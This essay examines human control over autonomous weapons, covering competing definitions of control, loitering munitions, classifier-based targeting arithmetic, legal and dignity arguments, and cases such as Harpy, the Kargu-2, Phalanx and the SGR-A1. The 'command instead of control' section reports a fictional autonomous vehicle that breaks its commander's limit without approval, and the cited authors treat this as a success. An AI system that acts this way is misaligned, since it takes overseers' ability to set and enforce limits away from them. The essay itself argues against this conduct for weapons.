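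Under a strict reading of the tracking condition, many simple weapons would not count as under human control. A seeker that registers only radar echoes, for example, cannot respond to a white flag. It is also somewhat unclear whose reasons count when people disagree, since the designer may have wanted a cautious weapon and the commander a fast one.

### Where to set the limits

In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC divided practical measures for human control into three groups. The first limits the weapon itself: the types of target, the area, the duration, the scale of its effects, and what it does if something fails. The second limits the environment, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them out while it operates. The third concerns how people interact with the weapon, such as supervising it and being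 able to step in.

This list of tools shows what a commander gives up by removing one of them. Without a radio link, for example, all the control has to come from limits on the weapon and on its environment. The list does not define control, and it is not enough by itself to determine when control is lost.

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers funded by the German government, similarly divided control by when people exercise it. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018), a report on a panel event in Geneva, describes "control by design", which covers technical features such as the operator's interface, and "control in use", which covers procedures. Both require a person to understand the situation and have the option to intervene. The lowest level of control on the group's spectrum is "boxed autonomy", in which people gather the information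 and set the safeguards in advance. The machine then operates without immediate human understanding of the situation and falls back on predefined failure modes if it detects a problem.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that limits on where and when a weapon can operate usually can't replace a person. They accept such limits only if they are so tight that the targeting decisions can be reliably traced to a human operator. They propose a set of "if-then" rules that match the level of control to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Under these rules, a person has to choose the targets unless states have agreed on an exception. A supervisor with a veto is enough if the system only defends against objects such as incoming shells, and does so in a sufficiently structured setting. Swarming, loitering and learned behaviour all call for closer control because they make the weapon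 harder to predict.

### Control without judgement

The American government prefers to speak of human judgement rather than control. The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 required weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that American officials found "control" misleading and too restrictive, since it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input.

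The American delegation in Geneva argued that an operator who can control every aspect of a weapon still exercises little if any judgement when "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes that the weapon recommends. The delegation added that people can also exercise judgement through automation. A commander who thinks hard about which radar signals it is safe to attack, and sets the target profile accordingly, has used judgement even if the weapon later acts alone.

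The operator who approves by reflex is very similar to the person with the light bulb, whom Horowitz and Scharre use to show what *meaningful* control excludes. The dispute is partly about words, because "meaningful" already includes most of what the Americans mean by "judgement". Negotiators in Geneva have since moved to a phrase that contains both "judgement" and "control".

Judgement is about how well a person decides, while control also requires influence over what happens afterwards. A commander can exercise good judgement and still lose control, for example if a software fault sends the weapon towards the next harbour after a carefully considered launch. A rule that required only judgement could be satisfied at the moment of launch, whatever the weapon did next.

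American policy relies on more than judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh separate "direct control", such as an operator's power to override the machine, from "indirect control", the trust people can have in its performance because of testing and training. The directive mostly provides for indirect control, but it also requires a weapon to stop or request input when it cannot keep to the operator's intentions, which is a form of direct control.

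### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace "control" with "command" for a different reason. They take "control" to mean that an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene, which they think defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine. An enemy can jam the link between operator and system, and waiting for the operator takes time. Their model is "mission command", a philosophy with origins in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of the mission, the desired result and the limits. Subordinates then use "disciplined initiative", a term from military doctrine, to choose how to achieve that result. Meaningful human command would extend this relationship to machines.

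A fictional evacuation illustrates the idea. A commander orders an unmanned ground vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital by a partly covered route. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, and it reports this and carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves it.

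Hepworth and colleagues regard this as a success, because the vehicle exceeded a limit to serve the larger purpose. That seems reasonable for an evacuation. An officer can approve a detour after it has begun and order the vehicle back if necessary, but approving a missile strike after impact is useless. The vehicle in the story also gains freedom of action when it loses contact with its commander, whereas a weapon that loses contact should normally have less freedom to act.

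The story can't show that machines are capable of mission command, either. Its writers use it to revise an earlier assessment of six principles and conclude that all but mutual trust can apply to machines in some form. But their fictional vehicle interprets the order correctly, and the main doubt is whether a real one would. They do say that the machine should act within certified and bounded limits. Command is close to what others call control in advance if those limits are firm, but if the machine may relax some of them for the sake of the mission, someone has to specify which ones.

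Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of these weapons. A separate dispute is whether such a chain is enough to hold someone responsible for a particular strike.

### One hour over an empty sea

One case shows how much these accounts differ. The crew of a warship expects an enemy frigate to cross a square of open sea with sides of twenty nautical miles. A patrol aircraft has searched the square and found no vessels. The commander launches one loitering munition with a single warhead and no radio link. Its target profile is the radar signature and outline of that class of frigate. The munition circles for up to an hour, dives at the first match, and falls into the sea if it finds none.

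The verdicts below follow from the conditions that each account sets.

| Account | Is the munition under control? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Doubtful | A person launches it for a single strike, but nobody assesses the particular ship |
| ICRAC's 2014 standard | No | Nobody sees the area after launch or can abort |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, with proper testing and training | The commander knows the weapon, the type of target and the area |
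| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Probably not | The target has a crew, and nobody approves the strike |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | In part | The launch leads back to the commander, but the munition cannot recognise a surrender |
| American "judgement" | Yes | The commander considered the attack before launch |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Yes | The munition acts within the commander's intent |

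The SIPRI and ICRC categories describe the case well, but they do not determine whether it counts as human control. The weapon is strictly limited and the environment is favourable, but no one interacts with the weapon after launch.

"Empty" is a weaker condition than it sounds. A ship at 20 knots covers 20 nautical miles in an hour, so any ship within that distance of the square could be inside it before the hour is up. To rule this out, the aircraft would have to search the square and a band 20 miles wide around it:

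400 + (80 × 20) + π × 20² ≈ 3,260 square nautical miles.

That is about eight times the area of the square. If the munition flew for ten minutes, the band would be 3.3 miles wide and the total area about 700 square miles. Limiting the flight time therefore also limits which ships could reach the square during the flight. The target profile gives some further protection, since a ferry should not match the profile of a frigate, but that depends on how well the sensor works.

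The sharpest disagreement is between Horowitz and Scharre on one side and Amoroso and Tamburrini on the other. Amoroso and Tamburrini relax their rules for the high seas and deserts, where no civilians are present. Even there, they want a person to approve an attack on a crewed target, because the crew may be wounded or trying to surrender. They are also sceptical about the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has marked. Brimstone cannot loiter, so an operator who fires it must already believe the box contains valid targets, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still find a "missing link" between the operator and the choice of target. The Royal Air Force had an earlier version modified so that people could pick targets with a laser, because the autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

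The commander's decision is even less closely linked to a particular ship when the weapon is sent over empty sea in the expectation that a ship will arrive. But if an aircraft has just reported a frigate with nothing else nearby, and the weapon takes five minutes to reach it, the attack would be hard to distinguish from firing at a chosen ship. Somewhere between these two cases, the commander is setting a policy for targets rather than choosing one. None of the accounts defines that point in minutes or miles, and a single number is unlikely to suit every sea.

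Command differs from the rest if the frigate appears two miles outside the square in the fifty-eighth minute. A munition with bounded autonomy does not attack it and falls into the sea. A munition that acted like the evacuation vehicle could put the purpose (sinking the frigate) above the limit and pursue the ship into water that nobody has searched in preparation for the attack.

### Four questions

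Whichever word they prefer, these writers keep coming back to four questions about a weapon and the people who use it:

1. Could people foresee the effects?
2. Did the system stay bound to their intention?
3. Could they intervene in time?
4. Can someone answer for the result?

Foresight is the basis for the demands for information, testing and training, and for Himmelreich's definition. The commander over the empty sea has fairly good foresight, knowing the type of ship, the square and the hour, but not which frigate will come or what condition its crew will be in. The case of the operator who approves by reflex shows that a person must also have time to consider the information on the screen, and must actually consider it.

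Tracking and command both require a system to stay bound to an intention, which includes at least a purpose and limits. The evacuation vehicle kept to its purpose by exceeding its limits, whereas the munition that falls into the sea stays within its limits without achieving its purpose. For weapons, the limits should normally take priority because they often protect everyone except the target.

Nobody can intervene once the munition is in the air, and ICRAC would reject it for that reason alone. Most of the other positions would let foresight partly make up for this, as it does for a bullet or an ordinary missile. Foresight can do so when the munition flies for only minutes over water that someone has searched. The longer the weapon waits and the more crowded the area, the less the commander can rely on what they knew at launch, and the more it matters whether someone can still stop the attack.

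An armed force can always name an officer to answer for the mission, but doing so does not make the weapon more predictable. It is also hard to defend blaming that officer for a strike they could neither foresee nor stop.

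## Weapons that select their own targets

People say that a missile "selects" its target when it homes in on a ship the crew has picked out. They say the same of a bomb that scatters small guided charges over a tank column, and of a munition sent to wait for a class of frigate. Only the waiting munition strikes a target that nobody had in mind, because the commander specified only the class of ship. Most arguments about machines choosing whom to kill are about that case.

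### Homing, choosing within a group and choosing by profile

Homing is the oldest of the three. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew found a ship and fired at it. After 400 metres the torpedo began to steer by sound, as the American Fido did, but this only corrected the aim, because the crew had already chosen the ship.

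The American CBU-105 bomb, which was used in combat in Iraq in 2003, selects individual targets within a group of vehicles. According to CNAS, it steers itself to a group that a person has selected and releases 40 small charges known as "skeets". Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle and attack it. The pilot knows which group the bomb will attack, but not which vehicles in it the skeets will hit. The skeets work best over an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 17 acres.

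LOCAAS, an American loitering munition of the 1990s, was designed to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 2,300 times the area that the skeets cover) and attack anything that matched a profile in its library of approved targets.

These cases differ in how specifically the person launching the weapon could identify the target beforehand. The submarine crew could identify a particular ship, and the pilot a particular column. Someone launching LOCAAS could have specified only an area on the map and a description of a missile launcher.

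The difference depends more on how long the weapon can search than on how sophisticated it is. The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, both home in on the emissions of enemy radars. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that a HARM, with a range of 90 kilometres and a speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, flies for about four and a half minutes. A Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, staying in the air for 2.7 hours. A crew that fired a HARM with no particular radar in mind would probably waste it, so they have a practical reason to choose the target first. A Harpy crew doesn't have that reason, because the weapon has time to find a radar after launch.

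A weapon that chooses within a group can also end up choosing by profile. If the pilot's column is the only traffic on a desert road, every vehicle under the skeets is one the pilot meant to attack. But if the column has stopped in a town, the sensors have to separate its vehicles from everything else in the street. The rules have not settled the dispute over how loosely a person may define a "specific group".

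The Pentagon tested LOCAAS successfully but never fielded it. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and new weaknesses.

### How Harpy turns a radar signal into a strike

Harpy is designed to destroy air defence radars. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, a description from about 2006, gives the sequence:

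1. The crew plans the mission at a ground control station and programs a route and a patrol area.
2. A rocket launches Harpy from its canister. It flies to the area alone and can stay there for several hours.
3. Its seeker listens for radars. When it picks up a suspicious signal, the software compares it with a library of hostile transmitters and ranks the threat.
4. If the signal matches, Harpy goes into a near-vertical dive and steers towards the source.
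5. The warhead explodes just above the antenna.
6. If the radar goes silent before impact, Harpy can break off and resume its patrol. If it finds no radar at all, it destroys itself over an area that the crew chose beforehand.

Harpy needs no human action after launch. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025). IAI adds on its website that crews can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". These are sales claims, although they fit the older description. Bode and Watts note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) that it remains unclear whether any armed force has fielded weapons like Harpy in an autonomous mode.

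CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* takes a calmer view of Harpy, describing it as predictable because it cannot learn and attacks only within an area and a range of radio frequencies that an operator has chosen. Harpy does follow a predictable rule, but an operator can know exactly how it will treat a given signal and still not know which radars will transmit over the next two hours, or what stands next to them. Harpy's library identifies types of transmitter, but not whether the enemy has parked one beside a hospital. Whether an attack is proportionate may depend on that.

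A radar signal is about as good as target profiles get, because few civilians own an air defence radar. A radar crew can also protect itself for a while by switching the radar off. But Harpy breaks off its dive only because it has lost the signal it steers by, so it would continue if the crew surrendered and left the radar running.

Some later designs keep a person in the loop, while others can operate without one. The online forum Just Security reported that Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a person in the loop for selecting and engaging targets, as did a newer version of LOCAAS then in development. But IAI offers a smaller relative, the Mini Harpy, with either a person in the loop or fully autonomous operation. It has a camera as well as a radar seeker, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search for "stationary and moving targets of all types". If a target transmits nothing,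 the weapon can recognise it only by its appearance or heat, which is much harder than recognising a radar signal.

### How a drone matches an image

An image-based drone carries a camera and a classifier, which is software trained on many labelled pictures. In a typical design, the classifier draws boxes around objects in each video frame and gives each box a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.91". The designers or users set the minimum score for a match. If that threshold is 0.85, the tank counts as a match, and a truck with a score of 0.60 does not.

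The software then follows the match over several frames to rule out a false match caused by the light, and checks that the object is inside the permitted area. If there are several matches, the software ranks them by a rule. The drone flies at the highest-ranked object, correcting its course as the object moves across the picture, until the warhead goes off.

With a lower threshold, the drone misses fewer tanks but attacks more tractors. Unless the classifier separates the two perfectly, no setting avoids both mistakes, so whoever sets the threshold has decided how many attacks on tractors to accept for each extra tank hit, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

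Almost the same software can support homing or target selection. A drone is homing if an operator taps one of the boxes marking possible targets on the screen, and choosing by profile if it attacks the highest-ranked box without waiting for a tap. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertised most of them as needing a person to approve the target. At least eight also appeared to have some form of target recognition. Bode and Watts believe the munitions they examined have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without further human help, though they could not confirm this from public sources.

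### The same classifier on a busy road and an empty one

Suppose a classifier recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly matches 2 per cent of civilian ones. These figures are invented, but they seem reasonably good. A drone using the classifier searches a district with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, then an area with the same 20 military vehicles but only 10 civilian ones.

| | Busy district | Nearly empty area |
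|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 20 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 980 | 10 |
| Correct matches | 0.95 × 20 = 19 | 0.95 × 20 = 19 |
| Wrong matches | 0.02 × 980 = 19.6 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 49% | 99% |

In the busy district, a match is slightly more likely to be a civilian vehicle than a military one. The classifier is no worse there, but it has far more civilian vehicles to be wrong about. In general, with *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct matches is

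*dM* / (*dM* + *fC*).

Even if the classifier recognised every military vehicle, the share of flagged vehicles in the busy district that are military would rise only from 49 to 51 per cent. To reach 99 per cent there, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, from 2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. A commander could get the same result from the existing drone by using it only where there is almost no civilian traffic.

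The drone could be made to look twice and attack only after two matches, but the errors on the two looks are unlikely to be independent. A green civilian lorry that resembles an army lorry on the first look will probably resemble one on the second. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.04 per cent and the detection rate to about 90 per cent, so 98 per cent of matches in the busy district would be correct.

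The example in some ways assumes better conditions than the weapon may face in combat. Smoke, snow and camouflage can make a classifier do much worse than it did in tests, and the enemy will try to fool it. A commander also rarely knows how many civilian vehicles will be on the road in two hours. The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, but they can use other information, such as seeing a family get out of the car.

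Some existing weapons have avoided the problem of distinguishing targets from civilian objects by operating where civilians do not go. CNAS rates the risk from CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a torpedo at submarines, as extremely low. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

### Whether a profile can capture legal status

Even if every match were correct, the classifier would have established only what something looks like. A military lorry full of wounded soldiers still looks like a military lorry. The problem is worse when the target is a person, and critics have built a legal argument on it. It runs roughly as follows:

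1. The law allows attacks on enemy fighters and on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. It protects other civilians, and anyone who has surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action.
2. Which of these groups a person belongs to depends on conduct, intention and context, and can change within seconds.
3. A target profile is a set of measurable features that people fixed before the attack.
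4. No such set of features reliably separates the people whom the law protects from everyone else.
5. A weapon that attacks people on a profile match will therefore attack some protected people, and its users cannot know which.
6. Using it against people is therefore unlawful, unless someone checks each target or no protected people can be present.

Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, though a profile can include movement and posture as well as shape. The argument depends mostly on premise 4. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep. A badly wounded soldier lying beside his weapon can look like a sniper. A civilian who drives ammunition to the front may lose protection during the drive, but the ammunition crates look like any others from the air.

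Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) cites the ICRC's doubt that anyone could lawfully use autonomous weapons against people. The reason is that whether someone is a combatant depends too much on context to be encoded in a profile. Software that recommends people for attack, such as the Israeli army's Lavender, has the same problem, although a person is supposed to approve its output.

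Some signs of protected status are visible. Engineers could train a classifier to recognise a white flag or raised hands so that the weapon holds fire, and it would probably recognise many of them. But an unconscious soldier is also protected and can't give either signal. And if the enemy learned that raised hands stopped the drones, healthy fighters would start to fake surrender, and commanders would be tempted to switch the exception off.

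The step from 5 to 6 is weaker than it looks, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets but does not forbid every mistake. The argument is strong where a person could have checked the target and nobody did. It is less clear where jamming makes a human check impossible, since what is "feasible" depends on the circumstances. A critic would answer that the commander could then decide not to attack, which is usually true.

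Profiles of objects are safer, but some are safer than others. A warship is a military objective by nature, while a lorry becomes one through its use. Bode and Watts would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature. That would remove most of the difficult cases, but not all, because a warship's crew may be trying to surrender.

### Whether a machine could comply better than a soldier

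The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known reply in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that machines, though imperfect, could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when in doubt. It has no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and it can combine data from more sensors than a person can follow. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended attack against coded rules and block any that broke them.

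Arkin's reply changes the standard in premise 4. A profile that sometimes fails to recognise surrender would be acceptable, and even preferable, if soldiers failed more often.

Soldiers do misidentify targets. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused. Human operators made most of those misidentifications. In 1988, overloaded commanders on the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. CNAS suggests that better software for combining data might have prevented this.

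But the Afghan figures do not show that machines make fewer mistakes. People presumably did most of the identifying, so they would have made most of the errors even if they were better at it than any machine. Comparing the two requires error rates for both under the same conditions. The *Vincennes* case supports giving crews software that helps them identify aircraft, but they can use it and still make the decision themselves. Arkin's argument justifies letting a machine select targets only if the machine alone does better than a person with the same software, or if the person lacks the time or radio link to take part.

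The argument that a machine can wait before attacking is stronger. At a 2016 meeting of the ICRC, a speaker discussed the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where American marines had to tell civilians from fighters in a split second. The speaker said a machine could wait longer than a soldier for signs before targeting a person, but doubted that anyone could ever reliably foresee what a machine would do in a battle like that. A ground robot can wait because its owners can accept losing it. A small loitering munition may have half an hour of battery, so it cannot wait long, and waiting helps only if its sensors eventually detect a sign.

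Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would remove anger, one cause of war crimes, but it would also remove the soldier who refuses an unlawful order. If a government wrote a target profile that covered every man of military age in a district, the weapon would apply it. An ethical governor, which is software meant to block unlawful attacks, would not prevent this if the same government had written its rules.

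Arkin's claim is best treated as a hypothesis about machines that engineers might build. It is quite plausible for a narrow task such as recognising one class of radar. For recognising surrender, wounds or participation in hostilities, the claim needs to be tested in trials where soldiers and machines face the same scenes, because people's poor record in war is not enough to support it.

### The dignity argument

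Some critics would object even if Arkin won those trials. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a human must decide to use lethal force and bear the moral cost of each life lost. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. He drew on the idea of due process, under which the justice of a verdict depends partly on people having weighed the individual case.

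Their arguments differ in detail, but one can combine them like this:

1. Anyone who decides to end a person's life must take the value of that life into account.
2. Only a moral agent can do this, meaning someone who understands what death is and could choose to spare the person.
3. When a weapon selects a person by profile, no moral agent has considered that person.
4. To kill someone whom no moral agent has considered is to treat them as an object.
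5. This is wrong even if the person was a lawful target and the weapon worked perfectly.

Article 36 likewise says that reducing people to objects that a weapon senses is "an affront to human dignity". Writing for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues (2018) base a similar conclusion on the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the German constitution.

However, armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it. If premise 4 is correct, shelling the trench is wrong for the same reason, yet few people who make the dignity argument want to ban artillery. Its defenders can reply that the gunner directs fire at particular people in a particular place, whereas the user of a profile attacks whoever turns up and fits it. That is a real difference, but it does not obviously make the death worse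 for the person who dies.

Arkin replies that soldiers who murder prisoners show no respect for dignity either, and that a machine that prevented such killings would protect more people. A wounded soldier would presumably prefer whichever attacker was less likely to kill him. This is a serious point, but Arkin treats dignity as something to maximise, while Heyns and Asaro treat it as a limit on how people may kill. Courts observe limits of that kind, and few people would accept a criminal conviction by software alone, even if the software convicted fewer innocent people than juries do.

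Data on accuracy cannot settle that disagreement. The legal-status argument is therefore the better basis for a rule that states with different moral views could accept, because they can test its central premise. The dignity argument also has less force against a weapon like Harpy, which selects radars. It may kill people near the antenna, but it doesn't select them by matching them to a description.

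### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The claim that an autonomous weapon has already hunted people in battle comes mainly from one paragraph by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). It describes an offensive that the government in Tripoli began in March 2020. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

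The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that weighs 7 kilograms and can fly for about 30 minutes. Journalists widely reported that it had carried out the first autonomous attack on soldiers, but the paragraph about it by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya supports less than that. Bode and Watts point out that the panel did not state whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode, or whether its strikes killed anyone. The word "or" in the key sentence also leaves it unclear which weapon attacked which convoy. A lack of data connectivity is weak evidence that the drone chose its own target, because a drone that homes in on a vehicle an operator has marked doesn't need a data link either. The panel did write of a "fire, forget and find" capability, which implies that the weapon can search for targets, but this doesn't show that it did so in a particular attack.

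Hakan Güleryüz, chief executive of the drone's manufacturer, STM, said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. Yet Bode and Watts found that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". A 2018 promotional video showed the drone apparently identifying a parked pick-up truck and then striking it. After the UN report, STM's brochures described strikes as entirely under the operator's control.

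Bode and Watts think that STM changed its description of the drone, not the drone itself, which seems likely given the timing. STM is an unreliable source either way, since it had reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy when seeking buyers and to play it down after the bad publicity. The Kargu-2 may well have been able to select targets in 2020, but nobody has shown publicly that it did so in Libya.

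### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, much of the interest in autonomy comes from jamming. An operator usually flies a small attack drone by radio, and the link often fails near the target. With terminal guidance, the operator marks a vehicle while the picture is still good, and the software follows that vehicle the rest of the way.

Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a CSIS study, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would explain the demand for it. This is still the same kind of homing as the Wren's.

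There is much less public evidence of drones selecting their own targets than of terminal guidance. When Bode and Watts finished their catalogue in April 2023, they found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Investigators can recover a drone's computer and establish that it is powerful enough for this, but they cannot tell from that whether the drone or an operator chose the target on a given flight. The ICRC's 2026 position paper, which covers autonomous weapons everywhere, still found that an operator supervised almost all of them in real time. This evidence does not rule out that some drones in Ukraine selected their own targets in 2025 or 2026.

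A drone can also switch in flight from homing on a target the operator chose to selecting its own. Suppose an operator marks an army lorry, the link fails, and the lorry drives behind a barn. A few seconds later the software finds a lorry on the far side. If it is the same lorry, the drone is still homing. If it is a similar one, the drone is now attacking a target that nobody chose, and the operator, whose screen is blank, cannot tell. Designers can prevent this by making the drone abort when it loses sight of the marked vehicle for more than a second or two. The drone would then miss some targets it could have hit, and an army that is short of drones may prefer to let the software keep looking.

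## Weapons that start an attack themselves

Some weapons fire without anyone ordering an attack. In 2021 the ICRC described such a weapon as one that "self-initiates or triggers a strike" after a person has activated it. For example, an officer may switch a warship's defence gun to automatic for the night without having decided to attack anything. The gun will probably not fire before morning, but if it does, a radar reading will determine when. This differs from the case of a drone that loses the lorry its operator marked and hits a similar one, because there somebody did order an attack, even though the drone struck the wrong vehicle.

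### An ordered attack and a standing watch

Sometimes a person orders an attack and software controls only its timing. In the case of the frigate and the ferry, the commander decides to attack the frigate and has the fire-control software launch once the ferry is clear. A proximity fuse similarly times the detonation in the last few metres of a missile's flight.

People activate a weapon on a standing watch, by contrast, because an attack might become necessary, and nobody has decided that one will take place. One can tell the two cases apart by asking the commander, just after activation, whether there will be an attack. The commander in the frigate case would say yes, probably within the hour. An officer who has just mined a channel would say that it depends on whether anyone sails into it, and might well hope that nobody does, because a minefield that keeps every enemy ship in port has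 fully achieved its purpose.

The difference matters because the commander who orders the attack on the frigate can first consider holding fire, while the minelayer cannot consider this for a ship that has not yet appeared. In the middle of a war, this may matter little to a ship's crew, who will nearly always want to shoot down an incoming missile. It matters a great deal in a tense peace, when the first shot could start a war.

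Some cases fall in between. Launching the loitering munition over the empty sea is close to an ordered attack if a frigate is certain to cross within the hour, but the munition is keeping watch if one crosses about once a month.

### How mines and ship-defence guns begin to fire

The traditional naval mine explodes when a hull strikes one of its horns. Many later mines lie on the seabed and detect ships with sensors instead. A steel ship disturbs the earth's magnetic field, its engines and propellers make noise, and its moving hull lowers the water pressure beneath it. The fuse may require two or three of these signals together, which makes it harder for minesweepers to set the mine off with a decoy. Some mines also have a ship counter, which the minelayer can set so that the mine lets four ships pass and explodes under the fifth.

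The minelayer therefore knows where an explosion will happen, but not when or under which ship. Scharre and Horowitz think debates about autonomous weapons usually leave mines out partly because a mine is simple and predictable and stays where it is. They add that people keep control of a minefield only if they have accurate records and hold the area. Some mines release a torpedo. Besides the American CAPTOR, which is no longer in service, Scharre and Horowitz mention the PMK-2, which Russia and China still had in 2015. Because the torpedo can follow a ship, even the place of the explosion is uncertain, and the mine starts to resemble a loitering munition.

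The American Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun used as a ship's last defence against missiles, so it has to work in seconds. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, quotes a US Navy description in which Phalanx carries out every step itself, from searching for a target to checking whether the target has been destroyed. One radar scans around the ship, and a computer works out the speed and course of each contact. If a contact is fast enough, close enough and heading for the ship, a second radar tracks it and the gun opens fire. This radar also follows the shells, so the computer can correct the aim while the gun is firing.

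A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. If a sailor needs four seconds to understand the screen and press a button, the missile is 1.2 kilometres closer and the gun has 40 per cent less time to fire. Avoiding this delay is the main reason for having an automatic mode, and a good reason to have one.

Aegis connects a warship's radar and computers to missiles that can reach targets far beyond the range of Phalanx. Its crew enters rules in advance about features such as a contact's speed, height, course and identity. In some modes, a contact that meets the rules only triggers a recommendation, and a person has to approve the launch. In the automatic mode, the ship launches a missile at the contact unless somebody stops the launch. With the same radar and missiles, a setting therefore determines whether a person has to start the attack.

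The longer range makes the automatic mode more dangerous. An object that meets Phalanx's criteria is fast and already very close to the ship, and few harmless objects are both. A contact eighty kilometres away that seems to be approaching could be an airliner on its normal route.

Armed forces have reduced this danger mainly by restricting when and how they use automatic modes. According to an ICRC contribution published by the Australian organisation SafeGround (2025), users of missile defences try to keep civilian aircraft out of the area while the automatic mode is on. Scharre and Horowitz point out that the operators are on the ship or base that the system defends, so they can disable the hardware by hand if the software fails. They may be too late to stop the first wrongful shot, but can still prevent more.

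### What is disputed about the SGR-A1

The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, aims at people. Samsung Techwin developed it for the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the fortified strip between the two Koreas. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can pick out a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. The gun can call out a warning and recognise when an intruder drops a weapon and raises both hands. If the intruder does not surrender, its machine gun can hit them from up to 800 metres away.

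Accounts differ on whether the gun can open fire without a human order. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built it, said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot can make that decision, since otherwise Yoo would not have needed to say that it shouldn't. He also cites descriptions of an autonomous function by Ronald Arkin, by several news outlets, and in a California Polytechnic State University report for the US Office of Naval Research.

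Samsung denied that its robots could fire on their own. The company told a magazine in 2007 that a person had to use a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". A report by Army Technology on a trial at a guard post is closer to Samsung's account, since it describes a robot that alerted a command centre and that operators could order to fire.

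Yoo's remark is weak evidence, because an engineer might say the same about a gun he had designed to need human approval. The California report is better evidence, but the news reports may have repeated one another. Samsung's denials are also weak evidence, since Velez-Green notes that South Korea had already received bad press over "killer robots" and could hardly have admitted to an automatic mode. He concludes that no outsider can be sure, and he cites no case in which the gun shot at a person by itself. The SGR-A1 is therefore a good example of what a sentry gun might do, but it does not prove that any state has let one start an attack itself.

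If the automatic mode exists, its target profile is extremely simple. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. He defends this by arguing that the zone has no civilians and that most North Korean refugees escape through China. But the South Korean farming village of Daeseong-dong lies inside the DMZ, and some refugees do not escape through China. The gun would have to recognise, for example, that a North Korean soldier walking south to defect is harmless.

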